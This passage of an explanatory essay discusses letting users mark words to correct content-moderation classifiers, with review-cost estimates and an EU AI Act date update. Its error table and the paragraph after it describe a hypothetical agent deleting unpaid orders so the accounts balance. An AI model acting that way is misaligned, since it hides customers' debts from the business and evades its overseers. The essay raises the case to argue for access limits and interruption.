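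These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

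### Errors that word edits do not reach

Word edits suit errors when the cause shows in a few words and a lay reader can recognise it as a mistake. The bakery bug meets both conditions, but many failures of current language models do not.

| Error | Example | What a word edit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | "Muslim" triggers a flag | Identify the word to test and correct |
| Missing knowledge | A chatbot recommends a bakery that closed last week | Mark the answer as wrong, without supplying the missing fact |
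| Long reasoning | A mistake early in a budget affects 40 later steps | Mark a wrong step, without redoing the rest |
| Harmful course of action | An agent deletes unpaid orders to make the accounts balance | Very little, because each command may look ordinary |

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. It may cause harm through the order of its actions, or because it has access to something it should not have touched. For example, the agent in the table deletes unpaid orders by opening the order list, removing a record and updating the total. Each command is routine, but together they hide money that customers owe. Preventing such behaviour requires limits on what agents can access and a way to interrupt them while they act, because changing word scores in the next version would come too late.

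### How long reviewing would take

Suppose a news site receives 10,000 comments a day. At XMD's rate of 60 seconds per text, which is based on only two graduate students, checking the highlights on every comment would take 167 hours, or 28 people working six hours each. If the classifier flags 5% of comments, checking only those 500 would take a little over eight hours, or 25 hours if three people check each one.

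The site can find a common bug much faster by sampling. If 50 of the 500 flagged comments are harmless ones that mention Muslims, a random sample of 30 flagged comments has about a 96% chance of including at least one, and an annotator could read the sample in half an hour. A sample of 30 from the whole day's 10,000 comments would have only a 14% chance. A platform with ten million comments a day could use the same sample size if the proportions stayed the same.

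Missed hate speech is harder to find. If 20 hateful comments are among the 9,500 that the classifier passed, a reviewer who read a random 100 would spend an hour and 40 minutes and have only a 19% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing highlights on flagged comments does little about these misses.

### The case for keeping the channel open

Users can do some of this searching at almost no cost to the company. They find a false alarm when their own harmless comment disappears, and a miss when they read an insult that stayed up. Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) also point out that users may be the first to notice when a deployed model starts to fail because the world has changed since its training.

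A mark on a word is also more specific than a complaint. If several people strike out "Muslim" in harmless comments, the developer knows which word to vary in matched test sentences and which group's error rates to check. If a general-purpose language model moderates the comments, the developer could correct it without a penalty or an adapter by adding an instruction that a group's name alone is not evidence of hate, then run the same tests.

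The strongest argument for the channel is that the people affected by the errors can use it. A Muslim reader may recognise an innocent use of a religious term that a moderation team would misjudge, and needs no training in machine learning to mark it. A majority vote could easily discard that mark, or a similar one on a reclaimed slur. A company can avoid this by treating each edit as a report to investigate, so that one well-founded objection is enough to start a test but not to change the model.
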